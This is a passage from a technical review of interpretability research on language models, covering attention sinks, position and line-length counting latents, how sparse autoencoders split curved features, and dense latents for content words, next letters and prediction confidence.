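1. In the early layers, attention applies the same fixed linear transformation to the first token in every text. This pushes its activation towards a particular trigger direction.
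2. A block of neurons responds to that direction roughly quadratically, so doubling the alignment quadruples the output. It writes enormous values into a few entries of the vector.
3. The huge values persist in the residual stream until a block near the end cancels them.
4. Before each attention block the model rescales the vector to a standard length. The few huge entries swamp the rest, and first tokens with different meanings become almost the same vector. Attention heads can then learn to recognise it.

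In seven models, between 98% and 99.9% of the vocabulary triggered the huge values when placed first, so the token's identity hardly matters. This fits the narrow range of activations in GPT-2. The details vary between models. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), most of the growth in GPT-2 models comes from attention, and the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3.

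Gao and colleagues also found some evidence that this direction matters in GPT-2. When they replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, the first token's reconstruction was proportionally among the most accurate, yet the replacement damaged the model's predictions there unusually badly. They think the huge component mainly serves attention from later tokens. If so, the label "first token" correctly describes where the latent fires but not what the direction does. The label may also be incomplete for other models, because full stops and line breaks can develop the huge values too in the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied.

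The huge values can be greatly reduced while the sinks remain. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, one of them with an extra rescaling step after each block. In that version, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of how common sinks are hardly changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. It also predicted text slightly better than the version without the extra step. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that the huge values stabilise training by absorbing the pressure that sinks put on the first token during learning.

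Sinks are harder to remove. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes dedicated sink tokens as a practical remedy, but *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that some heads in a newer model kept using the first token even though the model had a learnable sink. SAEs trained on current models will therefore probably still learn a first-token direction, though its strength will depend on the model's design.

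### Trackers of context, paragraph and sentence in Gemma 2 2B

Gemma 2 2B uses rotary encoding, so its input contains no position vectors for an SAE to recover. The rotations convey only how far apart two tokens are. To represent absolute position, a rotary model has to work it out from some fixed point. Mannes and colleagues found that rotary image models use the edge of the picture. Probes recovered a patch's row and column with 95 to 100% accuracy at the border, but only 14 to 56% in the interior.

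*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) found that a linear probe explained 99% of the variation in absolute position in the first layer of a model with position vectors, but only 10% in a rotary version. Tokens in those models can attend to text on both sides, whereas tokens in Gemma can't attend to later text, which makes the start of the text easier to identify.

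In their study of dense latents, Sun and colleagues looked for latents in Gemma that track position in the context, the paragraph or the sentence. They ran 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens through the model and projected each activation onto every dense latent's decoder direction. They then compared the projections with proxies for the three positions: the distance from the start of the passage, the last line break and the last full stop.

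The test for position latents used Spearman's rank correlation, which correlates the ranks of the projection and the distance rather than their values. It equals 1 if the projection always rises with distance and −1 if it always falls, however uneven the steps. A latent counted as a position latent if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. By this test, sentence and paragraph trackers are prominent before layer 10, while context trackers appear throughout the model.

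The cutoff is lenient because a correlation of 0.4 means that distance accounts for only 16% of the variation in the ranks, so a latent can pass while mostly reflecting something else. The test also uses projections from every token, including those on which the latent is inactive. Sun and colleagues chose this because they suspected that the direction encodes position even when the signal is too weak to activate the latent. This is a reasonable way to study the model's direction, but it is less informative about when the latent fires.

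The test also misses some position latents. A direction whose activation peaks halfway through the passage and falls evenly on both sides has a rank correlation of zero with position, even though position determines it completely. One whose activation differs only on the first token also scores close to zero. The bumps at GPT-2's input and the first-token latent at layer 8 would therefore probably fail the test, so the absence of such latents from Sun and colleagues' categories is no evidence that Gemma lacks them.

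One example from layer 5 is a latent whose direction is strongest at the beginnings of paragraphs. Sun and colleagues added formatting line breaks to a text, and the pattern stayed the same. They conclude that the direction tracks real paragraph breaks and that distance from the last line break is only a proxy. The check rules out a simple count of distance from the last line break, unlike the count of characters within a line found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But this is a single illustrated example, and a direction that responds to changes of subject might behave the same way.

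Sentence and paragraph trackers are hard to tell apart partly because line breaks often follow full stops. When a latent passed both tests, Sun and colleagues counted it as a sentence tracker, so their chart may show too few paragraph trackers. Some latents may also blend the two, since sparsity does little to determine the directions of dense latents.

Sun and colleagues argue that a model always needs positional information, for instance to predict when a sentence will end. This is plausible, but they report no ablation or steering of the position latents. We have good reason to think that Gemma represents something close to these distances, but much weaker evidence that any single latent isolates a quantity Gemma uses.

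### Position latents in a model of molecules

Similar latents appear in MolFormer, a rotary model that reads molecules written as strings of letters, digits and brackets. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on it in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* and found that position latents were common in the early layers and less common in later ones. Unlike the latents at GPT-2's input, many of these combine position with a type of token. For example, one latent in layer 6 fires on closing brackets, and its activation weakens the later the bracket appears (rank correlation −0.99).

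Chemists can write the same molecule as several different strings by starting from different atoms. When Kenneth and colleagues compared standard strings with these alternatives, the early-layer latents that changed most were mainly position latents. Rewriting a molecule correctly in an unusual order disturbed the model's representation more than introducing chemical errors did. These latents evidently respond to where a symbol stands in the string, even when the molecule is the same. Kenneth and colleagues suspect that the disruption spreads from them into later layers, where other latents also change, but they did not test this by intervening on the position latents.

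## Counting characters in a line: Claude 3.5 Haiku and open-weight models

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines that end at a fixed width. A language model receives this text as a sequence of token numbers, with no visual layout. To predict the next line break, it has to work out how many characters each token contains, add them up since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. Position vectors like GPT-2's don't remove the need for this computation, because they number tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

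The main example from Gurnee and colleagues is a short passage about engineers choosing a chemical element, with a width limit of 50 characters. The third line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters so far. The obvious next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space and would bring the line to 51, so the line should break first. In a second version the atomic number is 50, and the next word, "tin", fits easily. (Strictly, the two finished lines are compatible with any limit from 49 to 52. The first has 49 characters, and adding its next word, "the", would have made 53. The model can only estimate the limit.)

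### From token lengths to a line break

The model's token embeddings reflect the length of each token, and attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a running character count. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends mainly to the last line break. After that, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. This gives a rough estimate of the number of tokens in the line, which the head converts into characters at about four per token, with a correction when the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short. Different heads switch at different distances from the line break, so their sum is more precise than any one of them. Five first-layer heads together account for 93% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

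The model measures the width of finished lines in a similar way and stores the result at the line-break tokens. It then has to compare the two numbers. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that do this by matching a query, which carries the current count, with a key at an earlier line break, which carries the width. A simplified version puts both quantities on a circle, where each character is a turn by a small angle ω. If the head turns the count forward by a further ε characters, the match between count i and width w is

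$$q_i \cdot k_w = \cos\big(\omega\,(w - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The match is strongest when w − i = ε, so the head responds most when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored both numbers along a straight line, the same operation would give a multiple of i × w, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line. This is one reason for a model to store a simple count on a curve.

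In Haiku's residual stream, the direction for a character count and the direction for the line width of the same value have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Inside a boundary head, the direction for each count aligns almost perfectly with that of a slightly larger width. One such head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output is nearly the same for 5 as for 17. Adding the outputs of three heads with different offsets separates all the values of characters remaining.

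Late in the model, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. In the aluminum example, 8 characters remain and the word needs 9. On real text, Gurnee and colleagues' version of this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a random place where the line should break above a random place where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku predicting a different word.

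### Ten latents along one curve

These findings came from a crosscoder with 10 million latents, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten whose averages rose and fell smoothly along the line. One fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and they overlap, so two latents are active for most character counts.

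Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance in these 150 averages. In this six-dimensional subspace, the averages form a twisted curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. A reconstruction from only the ten latents follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

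The 95% figure is for averages, and individual tokens are noisier. Probes trained to read the count after layer 1 were typically off by about five characters.

Every token in line-wrapped text has a character count, so the subspace is active throughout each line, even though each latent covers only part of it. Gurnee and colleagues call the subspace densely active. With two of ten latents active at a time, the average latent would fire on about a fifth of the tokens in such text, and less often in a mixed collection if it doesn't fire elsewhere. A search for dense latents could therefore miss this dense variable. An antipodal pair of latents can represent a straight line, but a curve in six dimensions takes more latents, and each fires less often.

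### Why examples did not reveal the label

At first, Gurnee and colleagues could not tell what these latents represented. Dozens seemed related to line breaks, but reading the passages on which they fired did not make the differences clear. The latent for 35 to 55 characters, for example, could fire in emails, court rulings and code, on nouns, commas or fragments of words. These tokens share only their distance from the last line break, which a reader would not notice without counting characters.

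This is a different problem from a snippet that is too short. At about four characters per token, a break 42 characters back is only ten or eleven tokens away, well inside the 32-token snippets that many automatic labels rely on. The evidence is there, but the labeller has to measure it. (For latents at the far end of a 150-character line, the break may fall outside the snippet as well.)

The latents became easy to interpret when Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at known widths from 15 to 150 characters and plotted activation against character count. A bump from 35 to 55 characters, in the middle of the line, could have several explanations on its own, but ten plots together show it as one of a series of bumps that covers the whole line.

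Another family of latents fires on line breaks and tracks how much room was left when the line ended. This helps predict the next word, because a word short enough to fit in that room would have gone on the previous line. These latents are even easier to mislabel, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it would be tempting to dismiss them as "newline" latents.

Character count is easy to name, so these latents were unlabelled only because the first search did not vary it. But it was hard to know which quantity to vary. Before using the dictionary, Gurnee and colleagues had tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress because they were testing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used the latents, which nobody could yet label, to find the right quantities.

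### Removing, replacing and misleading the count

To test whether Haiku uses the subspace, Gurnee and colleagues first set it to zero at one early layer. The model's prediction loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing a subspace can also damage unrelated features that share its directions, but this is less of a concern for a subspace that is always active, because superposition works best for features that are usually absent.

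A second experiment changed the count instead of removing it. At the end of the aluminum passage, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this at three adjacent early layers for the last two tokens, adjusting the second-to-last token's count to match. Changing only the part of the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining passed the same two tests. These interventions act on whole subspaces, so they show that Haiku uses the count but not that it uses any one of the ten latents as a unit.

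The third test used what Gurnee and colleagues call visual illusions. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@". In git diffs, which list changes to code, this string marks a place where counting might sensibly restart. If the heads also attend to "@@" in ordinary prose, inserting it there should disturb the count.

In the original aluminum passage, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same places, without changing the length of the line. Most lowered the probability only moderately, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. A few strings disrupted the prediction badly, mostly ones related to code or used as separators, such as "@@", "||" and ">>". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to be more disruptive.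 When the model was asked directly which of two lines was shorter, "@@" also made a line seem shorter to it than it was.

The illusion is good evidence because it was predicted from the mechanism before anyone had seen it. The comparison across strings is weaker evidence because code symbols could also change what kind of document the model predicts, and therefore the chance of a line break, without affecting its character count.

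### The same count in open-weight models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's activations, so *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same representation in models with public weights. The researchers, from the technology company T-Tech, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested whether each model predicted the line breaks. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count, then computed the principal components of the average activations at the best layer.

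| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe score (R²) | Best layer | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not reported | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for Gemma 3) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
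| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for GPT-2) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

Size alone does not explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of the breaks, while a Pythia model about a quarter of its size predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training data matters, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Models with better probe scores also don't always predict line breaks better. The smaller Pythia model has a slightly better probe score than the larger one but predicts far fewer breaks, so having the information in the activations is not enough to predict them well. Gemma 3 4B has a low probe score although its family predicts breaks well. It may represent the count in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

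Sinii and Balagansky then searched public SAEs for latents that track the character count, ranking latents by how much their average activation varied along the line. This method can find latents that peak in the middle of a line, which the rank-correlation test for position latents in Gemma 2 2B would miss. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the top latents peaks near character 62, and in Gemma 2 9B one peaks near 69. The peaks of the top 20 latents in each model cover almost the whole line. For both models, the subspace spanned by the selected latents contains nearly all of the curve formed by the average activations. GPT-2's latents were less clean and responded more at the ends of the line.

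The automatic labels for these latents often sounded plausible but missed their role in tracking position. Sinii and Balagansky do not report how many labels failed, so the error rate is unknown, but their results show that the problem affects ordinary SAEs as well as Anthropic's crosscoder.

The open models differ from Haiku in two main ways. In Haiku, a linear probe already reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, whereas none of the open models had its best score in the first two layers. The open models' average activations also lay mostly in three dimensions, rather than Haiku's six, and the next three components showed a less consistent pattern. T-Tech also found other differences in shape, including a helix that turns one way in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and the other way in Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2.

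Some of these differences may come from the methods. Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths, but Sinii and Balagansky used only one. When every line ends near character 150, the number of characters so far and the number remaining add up to about 150, so probing cannot show which of the two the model represents. Sinii and Balagansky's analysis was also purely correlational.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Three components accounted for 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Removing those three directions sharply increased the model's line-break error at every width tested, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had little or no effect.

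They also trained a small set of added weights to move the activations closer to an ideal helix, without training on the model's predictions. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But copying only the improved helix back into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside the three directions. Llama needs those directions to place line breaks well, but they do not fully account for its ability to do so.

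"Position in the line" may be too narrow a name for part of this mechanism. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences of a set number of words. They found three attention heads that compare the current position with the target length, using curves aligned much as in Haiku. The same heads do this when the model has to infer the target length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will have the same length. Replacing the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings made the model predict that the third would end near the shorter length.

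Dunefsky and colleagues then searched a large text collection for places where the heads' output indicated an approaching end. They found the last tokens of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables. They used probes rather than SAE latents, but a latent that followed the same signal would have examples that share almost no words or subjects, though "near the expected end" would describe them all.

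### How SAEs divide a curved variable

An SAE describes activations with separate directions, but some variables, such as the line count, need several dimensions at once. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines these variables as irreducible multidimensional features, which no rotation and shift can split into two parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, because knowing one could reveal nothing about the other. Dog breeds might also be reducible, because each could have its own direction and only one is present at a time. Points on a circle are irreducible, because the horizontal coordinate constrains the vertical one and both are usually nonzero.

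When an SAE has latents to spare, sparsity leads it to cover the plane of such a feature with many directions, as with GPT-2's position latents. Engels and colleagues used this to find these features, grouping latents with similar decoder directions and looking for irreducible shapes in what each group reconstructed. They found circles for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open language model.

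The model uses at least some of these circles. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and changed the starting day's position on the circle. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The SAE had divided the plane among several latents, which together preserved it. The plane recovered from them worked nearly as well at layer 8 as one fitted directly to the task, and it transferred much better to layer 6.

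It is less certain that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does, as expected if the representation moves around a ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers whether the preceding words instead shift the vectors for all seven days together. It tests the two explanations by swapping each day into the same passage, and its title suggests that it rejects the ring. If the model uses only seven separate points, one latent per day would describe them faithfully. The line's character count has no such natural divisions at 35 or 55 characters.

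*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a curved variable, or manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve and fires at every point on it. In shattering, different latents fire on different parts of the curve, with little overlap. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the curve. Haiku's ten latents are close to shattering, with some overlap between neighbours.

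Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. To reconstruct variables such as temperature, colour and date, the SAEs needed many more latents than the variables had dimensions. Some latents fired on years with the same last digit, and others on years in the same decade. A labeller who saw only examples from the first kind of latent might see 1957, 1967 and 1977 and miss the variable they belong to. Bhalla and colleagues argue that labelling such latents individually will yield either no meaning or a spurious one.

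Labelling latents as a group requires finding the group first. Bhalla and colleagues report that grouping latents by similar decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues' method does, failed for colours, days and temperature. Grouping them by which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. The comparison used only three latents per variable, so it doesn't settle which method is best. With the second method, they also found a family of latents that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

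Larger dictionaries could make the division worse. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, point out that an SAE may reduce its loss more by cutting a common curve into finer pieces than by learning a rare feature. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because most of its other latents went to a single manifold. They could not determine whether this happens in real models. In toy examples where the points also varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of adding latents levelled off early.

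Haiku's line count does not show this runaway division. Gurnee and colleagues found that crosscoders of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening, and suggest that the start of the line anchors them. The ranges are therefore less arbitrary than the directions inside Gemma's dense subspace, which changed with the random seed, but they are not completely fixed. Three latents all cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fires at all line widths, another fires more on wide lines, and the third fires more on lines that are nearly full. The label "20 to 45 characters" would be correct for each of them but would not distinguish them.

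## Word classes, punctuation and next letters: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B

Some of the densest latents that Anthropic has found in Claude 3.5 Haiku have simple descriptions, such as commas or line breaks, unlike the line-counting latents, which took careful plotting to interpret. Brian Chen and Joshua Batson described these dense latents in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of early results that the company asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They write that the team had previously often assumed such latents were noise or background activation.

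### Ten dense latents out of 30 million

The latents belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced for tracing the steps between a prompt and the model's answer. Instead of rebuilding the vector it takes in, a transcoder uses the vector that enters a block of neurons to predict what the block will add to the residual stream. In the cross-layer version, a latent at one layer can also help to predict the outputs of later blocks. In notation close to that of *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training these tools, the prediction for layer ℓ′ is

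$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{dec}^{\,\ell \to \ell'}\, f^{\,\ell}$$

where f^ℓ lists the activations of the latents at layer ℓ, and there is a separate decoder for each pair of layers. (The formula leaves out constant terms.) An SAE latent therefore describes part of what the model stores at one point, while a transcoder latent describes part of what it computes.

Chen and Batson inspected the ten densest of the transcoder's 30 million latents and found plausible interpretations for six. The densest fires on content words, the words that carry most of a sentence's meaning. Others respond to line breaks and commas. One is active where a sentence is unlikely to end, and another at possible ends of sentences or clauses.

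They had no convincing interpretation for the other four. They raise the possibility that these latents divide up a subspace that would be easier to interpret as a whole, as the seed comparison in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* suggests for SAEs. Nobody has tested this on the transcoder.

### Why a large dictionary should break up dense latents

A latent as general as "content words" is surprising in a transcoder with 30 million latents, which has room for very specific ones. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several narrower ones, could have divided it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where one SAE has separate latents for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L". A comma latent could split in the same way into latents for commas in lists, in dates and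 in code.

The sparsity pressure can also stop a general latent from activating on some inputs that have its property, without splitting the latent. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and demonstrated it on artificial data. A general property was present in 25% of samples and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. If each latent activated whenever its property was present, the dictionary would use an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per sample. The SAE instead added the general direction to the specific latent's decoder and left the general latent inactive when both properties were present. This uses only 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 active latents per sample and reconstructs the data equally well.

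In an SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires on that word instead, and its decoder direction includes a component for "starts with S". When they removed that component, ablating the latent no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

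If absorption were complete, the transcoder could have a latent for every common content word, each with the "content word" direction built in, and the general latent would rarely fire. Because the dense latents survive, Chen and Batson suspect that all ten have an interpretable role. That inference is slightly too strong, since a latent can reduce the transcoder's error without matching anything a person could describe. Partial absorption could also leave a latent dense but with gaps. The "content words" latent may well fail to fire on some content words that have their own latents, and a quick look at examples would easily miss this.

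### Opposite inputs without opposite effects

Dense SAE latents usually come in antipodal pairs, but Chen and Batson found no such pairs among the transcoder's dense latents. They joined each latent's decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector and measured the cosine similarity between these vectors. The two latents that seem most like opposites, "unlikely to end" and "possible end", have a similarity of only −0.14. The latents for content words, line breaks and commas, all from early layers, have similarities of about 0.5 with one another.

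The difference arises because SAEs and transcoders reconstruct different things. Suppose the model stores a quantity v that is positive where a sentence could end and negative where it could not. An SAE has to reconstruct v in both cases, which takes an antipodal pair. A transcoder has to predict what the neurons do in response to v. In an invented example, they might raise the chance of a full stop when v is positive and retrieve facts about the last noun when it is negative. These outputs need not point in opposite directions, even though the inputs do. The absence of pairs in Haiku is therefore not evidence against the pairs in Gemma's SAEs.

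### "Meaningful words" in Gemma 2 2B

Chen and Batson noticed that their content-word latent resembles SAE latents reported in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Sun and colleagues later tested for this kind of latent in Gemma 2 2B using the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with each word tagged by part of speech. They merged similar tags, such as those for singular and plural nouns, and recorded where each dense latent fired in 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens).

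For each word class, they measured how well membership in the class predicts whether the latent fires. The score is an AUC, like the one for Haiku's line breaks, but here both the prediction and the outcome are yes or no, so it reduces to an average of two shares:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,P(\text{in class} \mid \text{fires}) + P(\text{not in class} \mid \text{silent})\,\big]$$

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect match. Most single word classes were weak predictors, including verbs, articles, prepositions and conjunctions, but nouns and proper nouns together did fairly well. Sun and colleagues then pooled nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a class of "meaningful words", which scored about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers.

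Single word classes can score poorly even when a latent cleanly tracks a pooled class. Suppose a latent fires on every meaningful word and nothing else, and a quarter of those words are verbs. Its score for "verb" would be (0.25 + 1)/2, or about 0.63. If nouns and proper nouns together make up half of the meaningful words, they would score 0.75. A latent for the pooled class would therefore produce roughly the pattern that Sun and colleagues found.

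A score of 0.8 still allows many exceptions. Suppose a latent is described as firing on meaningful words, and it fires on 300 of 1,000 tokens, 285 of which are meaningful words. If 455 of the 700 silent tokens are not meaningful words, the score is (0.95 + 0.65)/2 = 0.8. The other 245 silent tokens are meaningful words, so the latent fires on only 54% of the meaningful words.

### An old category or a made-to-measure one?

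"Meaningful words" is close to what linguists have long called content words, as opposed to function words such as "the", "of" and "would". Sun and colleagues settled on this class only after narrower ones had failed, and they report no check on a second collection of text. Still, with so few candidate classes and so many tokens, the score is unlikely to be luck. The label is also more credible because Chen and Batson arrived at "content words" for a different model, using a different tool.

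The exact boundary looks somewhat arbitrary. The tag groups count interjections such as "oh" as nouns, and they include "quickly" but not "very", which has its own tag. Sun and colleagues seem to have little confidence in the test. When a latent passed the tests for several categories, they assigned it to the category whose test they trusted most, and they ranked "meaningful words" second to last.

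Proper nouns are a more serious problem. Sun and colleagues illustrate the category with a pair of latents from layer 2. One fires on words heavy in meaning, and the other fires on function words and proper nouns, even though the test counts proper nouns as meaningful. A latent from layer 3 fires selectively on proper nouns. The layer 2 pair, at least, seems to separate ordinary vocabulary from names and grammatical words. English has no ready-made term for either group. The human category captures much of what these latents respond to, but it may only approximate a different division that the model makes.

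We also don't know whether the model uses that division, because neither Sun and colleagues nor Chen and Batson report removing or steering these latents. Many words belong mainly to one class, so much of the information at layers 2 and 3 could come directly from the token embeddings.

### Latents for the first letter of the next token

By layer 25, Gemma 2 2B has almost finished turning its activations into a prediction. All that remains is to rescale the vector and multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. One can therefore estimate the effect of a latent with decoder direction d without running any text through the model:

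$$\text{effect on logits} = W_U\, d$$

For every latent in an SAE with 16,384 latents, Sun and colleagues took the 100 tokens it promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most. They called it an alphabet latent if at least 90 tokens in either list started with the same character, ignoring a leading space. They found 114 alphabet latents, of which 21 fire on more than 10% of tokens. These 21 make up about a fifth of all dense latents at the SAE's layer, which is the only layer where alphabet latents become dense.

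One latent fires on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens in its list start with T, including "TT", "TC" and "TG". Another fires on 11% of tokens and has 93 tokens starting with U in its list. Some latents are narrower, such as one that fires on only 0.6% of tokens and whose list contains "Br", "BR" and "bra". Sun and colleagues attribute these different levels of detail to feature splitting, which evidently has not removed the broad latents.

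Ninety matches out of 100 are very unlikely to occur by chance, but the test does not show that only the first letter matters. Many of the top tokens for the broad latents are short fragments or abbreviations rather than common words, so "short tokens starting with T" might be a better label than "T".

### The same latents by input and by output

The usual automatic labels show none of this, including those on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent in many SAEs. The table compares the labels of four latents with the tokens that each latent affects most. All four are from layer 25, but only the first is dense.

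| Latent | Activation frequency | Automatic label, from inputs | Tokens most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2651 | 11% | Mathematical or programming notation | U, UA, UT, UU |
| 12913 | 3.1% | Palaeontology, biology and species names | Promotes te, tes, tie, tology; suppresses TT, TR, TK |
| 584 | 0.86% | SQL queries | Promotes Po, PO, Pok, POL |
| 12677 | 0.63% | Marriage and relationships | Promotes i, ive, im; suppresses I |

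From the labels alone, these look like four unrelated topics. The tokens on which an alphabet latent fires may have nothing in common, because the latent concerns what comes next. The example text often shows the next token, but the labelling model is told to explain the marked token, and the studied model's prediction may be wrong anyway. Latents for the first letter of the current token, such as the "starts with S" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied, are much easier to recognise from examples, so the difficulty is not that spelling is an obscure concept.

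The output lists also show more than a first letter. Neuronpedia's full list for latent 584 includes the Japanese character ポ ("po"), so the latent is not limited to the Latin alphabet. For latent 12913, the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens on Neuronpedia are all forms of T. The latent promotes lower-case fragments and suppresses capitals, so it seems to concern what kind of T comes next.

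Latent 12677 probably represents the first-person pronoun in casual writing, although it looks like a latent for the letter "i". The tokens that Neuronpedia lists it as promoting include "im" and "ive", which people type for "I'm" and "I've", and several forms of 僕, an informal Japanese word for "I". The label about marriage and relationships then makes some sense, because people often discuss those subjects in the first person.

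Labels based on inputs also depend on which texts the examples come from. In another note in the same Anthropic collection, Chen and Jack Lindsey describe latents whose published examples seemed to be specifically about making bombs. When they tried more varied prompts, one of these latents fired more strongly on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" than on "How to make a bomb". Multiplying a decoder direction by W_U uses no example texts, so it avoids this problem.

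Reading a latent by its output leaves out everything that later layers do with the latent's direction. This hardly matters at layer 25, but it could make the result meaningless for a content-word latent at layer 2. *Query Lens* tries to address this by including effects that pass through later parts of the model and by considering a latent's inputs and outputs together.

Even at layer 25, knowing what a latent does may not explain when it fires. Sun and colleagues list a latent for R that fires on 16% of tokens, but only about 2 or 3% of words in ordinary English begin with R. If the latent promotes R, at most about one in five of its activations can come just before a word that begins with R. If it suppresses R, nobody has explained why the model would do so on those tokens. The latent might also be a sum of sparser predictions of individual tokens that begin with R, in which case "next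 letter is R" would not be a separate variable in the model.

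## A pair of latents that regulates confidence in Gemma 2 2B

Multiplying decoder directions by the unembedding matrix revealed the alphabet latents. This method returns mostly junk tokens for another large group of dense latents at the same layer, because their directions lean towards a part of the residual stream that barely affects the logits. One pair in the group still has a clear function, which is to help set how confident the model's prediction is.

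### How extra length flattens a prediction

The rescaling step between layer 25 and the unembedding is called RMSNorm. For a residual stream vector x, leaving out some learned constants,

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and n is its number of entries, 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. Now split x into u, which affects the logits, and z, a part at right angles to u that W_U maps to almost zero. The product W_U x hardly changes when z is added, but the length of x grows:

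$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}\;W_U\,u}{\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert z\rVert^2}}$$

So z shrinks every logit by the same factor. Suppose u has length 10 and, without z, three candidate tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Adding a z of length 17.3 doubles the length of the whole vector to 20, which halves the logits.

| Logits | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
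| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 nats |
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 nats |

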